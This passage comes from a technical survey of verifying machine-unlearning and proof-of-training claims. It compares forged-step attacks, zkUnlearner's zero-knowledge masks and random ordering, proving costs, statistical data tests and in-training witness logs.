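Baluta and colleagues also tested how the error from a forged step changes as training continues. They took checkpoints from LeNet5, ResNet-mini and VGG-mini, forged a step using the closest of 400 candidate minibatches, and trained onward from the resulting parameters with the original data. For LeNet5 and ResNet-mini, the largest difference in any one parameter grew over the next 3,000 steps. For VGG-mini, the largest of the three networks, it shrank at first and took about 8,000 steps to exceed its starting value.

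Rounding alone had a similar effect. In experiments from five checkpoints, adding up the gradients of the same 1,024 examples in two different orders gave totals that differed by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ to 5 × 10⁻¹⁴. Both versions were then trained on identical minibatches. The largest parameter difference between them was 0.0003 to 0.002 after one epoch and 0.003 to 0.006 after five. In one of the five cases, the gap doubled about 32 times in the first epoch but only three or four times over the next four epochs.

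Whether a gap grows depends on the curvature of the loss, meaning how quickly its slope changes. If two copies of a model differ by a small gap e and both take a step on the same minibatch, the new gap is roughly

(1 − ηh) · e

where h is the curvature in the direction of the gap. With a learning rate η of 0.01 and h = 1, each step shrinks the gap by 1%, and after 1,000 steps only 0.004% of it remains. With h = −1, each step enlarges it by 1%, and after 1,000 steps it is about 21,000 times larger. A neural network's loss has directions of both kinds. Very strong positive curvature, above 200 in this example, also makes the gap grow, because each step overshoots.

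Dixit and colleagues prove a stability result, Theorem 1, for strongly convex losses, whose curvature is always at least some positive number μ. The theorem also assumes that the curvature never exceeds L and that the learning rate η is at most 1/L. An ordinary training step then multiplies the gap between the two models by at most 1 − ημ. A later step with a substitute example can widen the gap again, but the theorem requires the two examples' gradients to differ by at most μ times the current gap. The substitute therefore adds at most ημ times the gap, which is no more than the step removed. The final models are closer together than δ₀, the difference between the two gradients at the first replacement.

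That condition on the substitute is demanding because the two gradients must agree more closely as the gap shrinks. Strong convexity is also restrictive, since logistic regression with a penalty on large weights has it but neural networks generally do not. The theorem and the experiments are compatible because the effect of a forged step can fade in a simple model and grow in a network.

Checking each step from its logged checkpoint does not reveal this growth. In the one-parameter model, a substitute gave 0.81 instead of the logged 0.8. The verifier loads 0.8 to check the next step, so nobody computes the path that starts from 0.81.

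A verifier could continue from 0.81 instead, but rounding errors also grow over a long rerun of honest training. If the arithmetic repeats exactly, the first forged step already fails, so the long rerun is unnecessary.

Divergence therefore supports Baluta and colleagues' objection to defining forging by approximate matches, but it does not give the verifier a better test.

When the owner saved few checkpoints, the tolerance has to allow for more honest drift. In Su and colleagues' tampering tests on Qwen3-4B, no attempt succeeded under an l2 limit when checkpoints were five steps apart, but 31% succeeded when they were 400 steps apart.

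### When every step is correct

An owner can still defeat an audit that requires exact arithmetic. Suppose the owner agrees to retrain without the deleted image. At each step, the owner searches the remaining data for the minibatch whose update brings the new model closest to the old run's next checkpoint, then trains on that minibatch. Because each search uses the old run's checkpoint as its target, it can correct some of the drift from earlier steps. The new model ends up near the old one, but its log is a true record of the retraining, so an auditor can reproduce every step exactly, and a cryptographic proof of the calculation is valid.

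Here the log is exact, but the new model only approximates the old one. A verifier who compares each new checkpoint with its own recomputation never measures the distance to the old model. The owner still has to do a training run, so the motive is to keep what the model gained from the data. *zkUnlearner* treats closely matching gradients as preserving the deleted example's influence, but its experiments do not measure how much of that influence survives.

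The framework builds on a zero-knowledge proof, which lets the owner show that a calculation is correct without revealing the data or the model. The owner commits to the dataset and to a mask, which is a list of ones and zeros. The proof multiplies each example's contribution to the gradient by its mask value, so a zero removes the example. In later rounds, the framework combines the new mask with the old one so that the owner cannot turn a zero back into a one.

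The mask removes the example itself, but the owner could still imitate it with other examples. *zkUnlearner* therefore uses a verifiable random function, instead of the owner, to choose the minibatches. The function turns the owner's secret key and an input into a random-looking number and a proof that anyone can check. The number's remainder after division picks an example. An owner who could freely choose minibatches of ten from 1,024 examples would have about 3.3 × 10²³ options at each step. A fixed random order leaves only 103 minibatches per epoch, which the owner must use in sequence.

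This makes a close match much less likely, but *zkUnlearner* does not calculate the remaining probability. The owner must also have no control over the key or the input, because otherwise they could generate many orders and keep the most convenient one.

Choi and colleagues derive the order of the training data from the dataset itself. The owner hashes every example, combines the hashes with a 32-bit number of the owner's choice, and uses the result to seed both the starting weights and the data order. The owner can therefore try about four billion orders, far fewer than the 2^1,062 possible minibatches of 100 at a single MNIST step.

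Their method also blocks the original kind of forgery. Removing one image from the dataset changes the seed, and with it the starting weights and the order of all the examples. The old run no longer matches the new dataset, so a verifier can reject the log before recomputing any steps. If the owner instead declares a dataset without the image but secretly includes the image in a minibatch, the seed determines which example the log must list in its place, so the owner cannot search for a better substitute. The owner must have used the method from the beginning, and it does not work for reinforcement learning, where the data do not exist in advance.

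### Looking for gradient replicas

A random order does not help if the dataset contains another example with nearly the same gradient, such as a duplicate. *zkUnlearner* calls such an example a gradient replica. For each example in a minibatch, the owner has to prove whether

‖gₘ − gᵤ‖₂ ≤ ξ

where gₘ is that example's gradient, gᵤ is the deleted example's gradient, and ξ is a threshold. The verifier treats any example within the threshold as suspicious.

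The threshold is hard to choose because most gradients are small late in training. Two gradients of length 0.001 can differ by at most 0.002, so a fixed threshold of 0.01 would flag every such pair, even if one image shows a three and the other a seven. The check also compares examples one at a time, so it misses a group whose gradients add up to the right total. The random order has to prevent that case. The owner also has to keep the deleted example, because the check needs its gradient at every step.

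*zkUnlearner* suggests removing the replicas as well, but leaves open how to do so fairly. A replica may belong to someone else who wants it in the model. A malicious contributor could also use deletion requests to get other people's data removed.

### What the proofs cost

The timings in *zkUnlearner* are for one training step with a minibatch of 50, on a desktop processor:

| Task | Time |
|---|---|
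| Prove one step of linear regression | 0.37 seconds |
| Prove one step of a small neural network | 0.94 seconds |
| Prove the replica check | 0.62 seconds |
| Verify a proof | 0.2 seconds |
| One-time setup | 8.9 seconds |

The network has four inputs, four hidden units and four outputs, while LeNet has over a thousand times as many parameters. Proving time grows in proportion to the number of steps, so 6,000 steps of the tiny network would take about 94 minutes, and the replica check would take another hour. The proof stays at 192 bytes. These figures do not include the random function.

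Proofs now exist for much larger models, mostly for fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports proving times of 122 to 249 seconds per step for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. Proving 10,000 steps would therefore take between 14 and 29 days. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports 16.8 seconds per step in its faster setting, or about 47 hours for 10,000 steps, and a laptop can verify the combined proof in 0.13 seconds. That system also lets a verifier check how the owner selected each minibatch. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026) argue that such proofs can scale to the largest training runs.

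The provers that Xia and colleagues measured convert the model to whole-number or fixed-point arithmetic, which removes one of the gaps between Baluta and colleagues' theorem and real training. The equations in each prover's proof must hold exactly, so an owner who swaps a minibatch but keeps the old checkpoints cannot rely on a near match.

A proof of training still covers only the dataset the owner committed to, which may contain someone else's records. Sharma adds a membership check for linear and logistic regression. A bank publishes a commitment to its private records, and the auditor learns which of the trainer's examples are among them without seeing the data. At the largest size tested, proving a step took about three seconds, and each membership check took 4.5 milliseconds.

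The protocol has an acknowledged gap. It uses one commitment to prove the training and another to check membership, but does not yet ensure that both contain the same data. A dishonest trainer could put the bank's records in the first and harmless substitutes in the second, without having to match any gradients.

### Testing whether the listed data look normal

Dixit and colleagues propose statistical tests that would look for unusual examples in the listed minibatches. These tests may catch invented images, but they are much less convincing against search-based attacks, which substitute ordinary images from the real dataset. If the owner replaces one image at each of ten steps in the 6,000-step run, only ten of the log's 600,000 entries change.

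An auditor can learn more by counting how often each image appears, but not if training draws images at random with replacement, because the counts then vary by chance. Over ten epochs each image appears ten times on average, but about 200 of the 60,000 would appear at least 20 times. Even if the owner used the same substitute at all ten steps, its ten extra appearances would not stand out, and ten different substitutes would gain only one each.

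Chang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification*, also argue that fabricated training data differ in distribution from honest data. They want to catch a thief who steals a model and invents a training history for it. The verifier generates synthetic data that reproduce stretches of the logged training path, trains new models on them, and measures those models' accuracy on real test data. Synthetic data generated from a thief's path should be poor, so the new models should be less accurate. But an owner who forges a deletion has checkpoints from real training, so this test would probably accept them.

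### Records made during training

An owner has much less room to forge if each minibatch is recorded during training. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) use a program that runs alongside the training software and records every update as it happens. Each entry contains fingerprints of the weights before and after the update and hashes of the minibatch, and is cryptographically chained to the previous entry. The program also replays a random 1% of the updates. For a model with two billion parameters, it increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%.

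An owner who receives a deletion request after training cannot swap a minibatch in this record without breaking the chain, however close the gradients are. A verifier can ask whether the run used a particular example or left it out.

An owner who plans the deception before training could give the program a false minibatch, which only the replays can expose. If 1% of updates are replayed, the chance of detecting an owner who uses ten false minibatches is about 10%, and it reaches 95% at about 300. Liu and Sharma report near-certain detection when the amount of data is large enough to poison a model, but hiding one photograph takes far fewer false entries.

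The system also assumes that the trainer, who controls the computer, cannot forge or modify the recording program. The security proof relies on cryptographic attestation of that program. Liu and Sharma's faster version relies on obfuscated code, and a trainer who reverse-engineered it might be able to write a clean record for any run.
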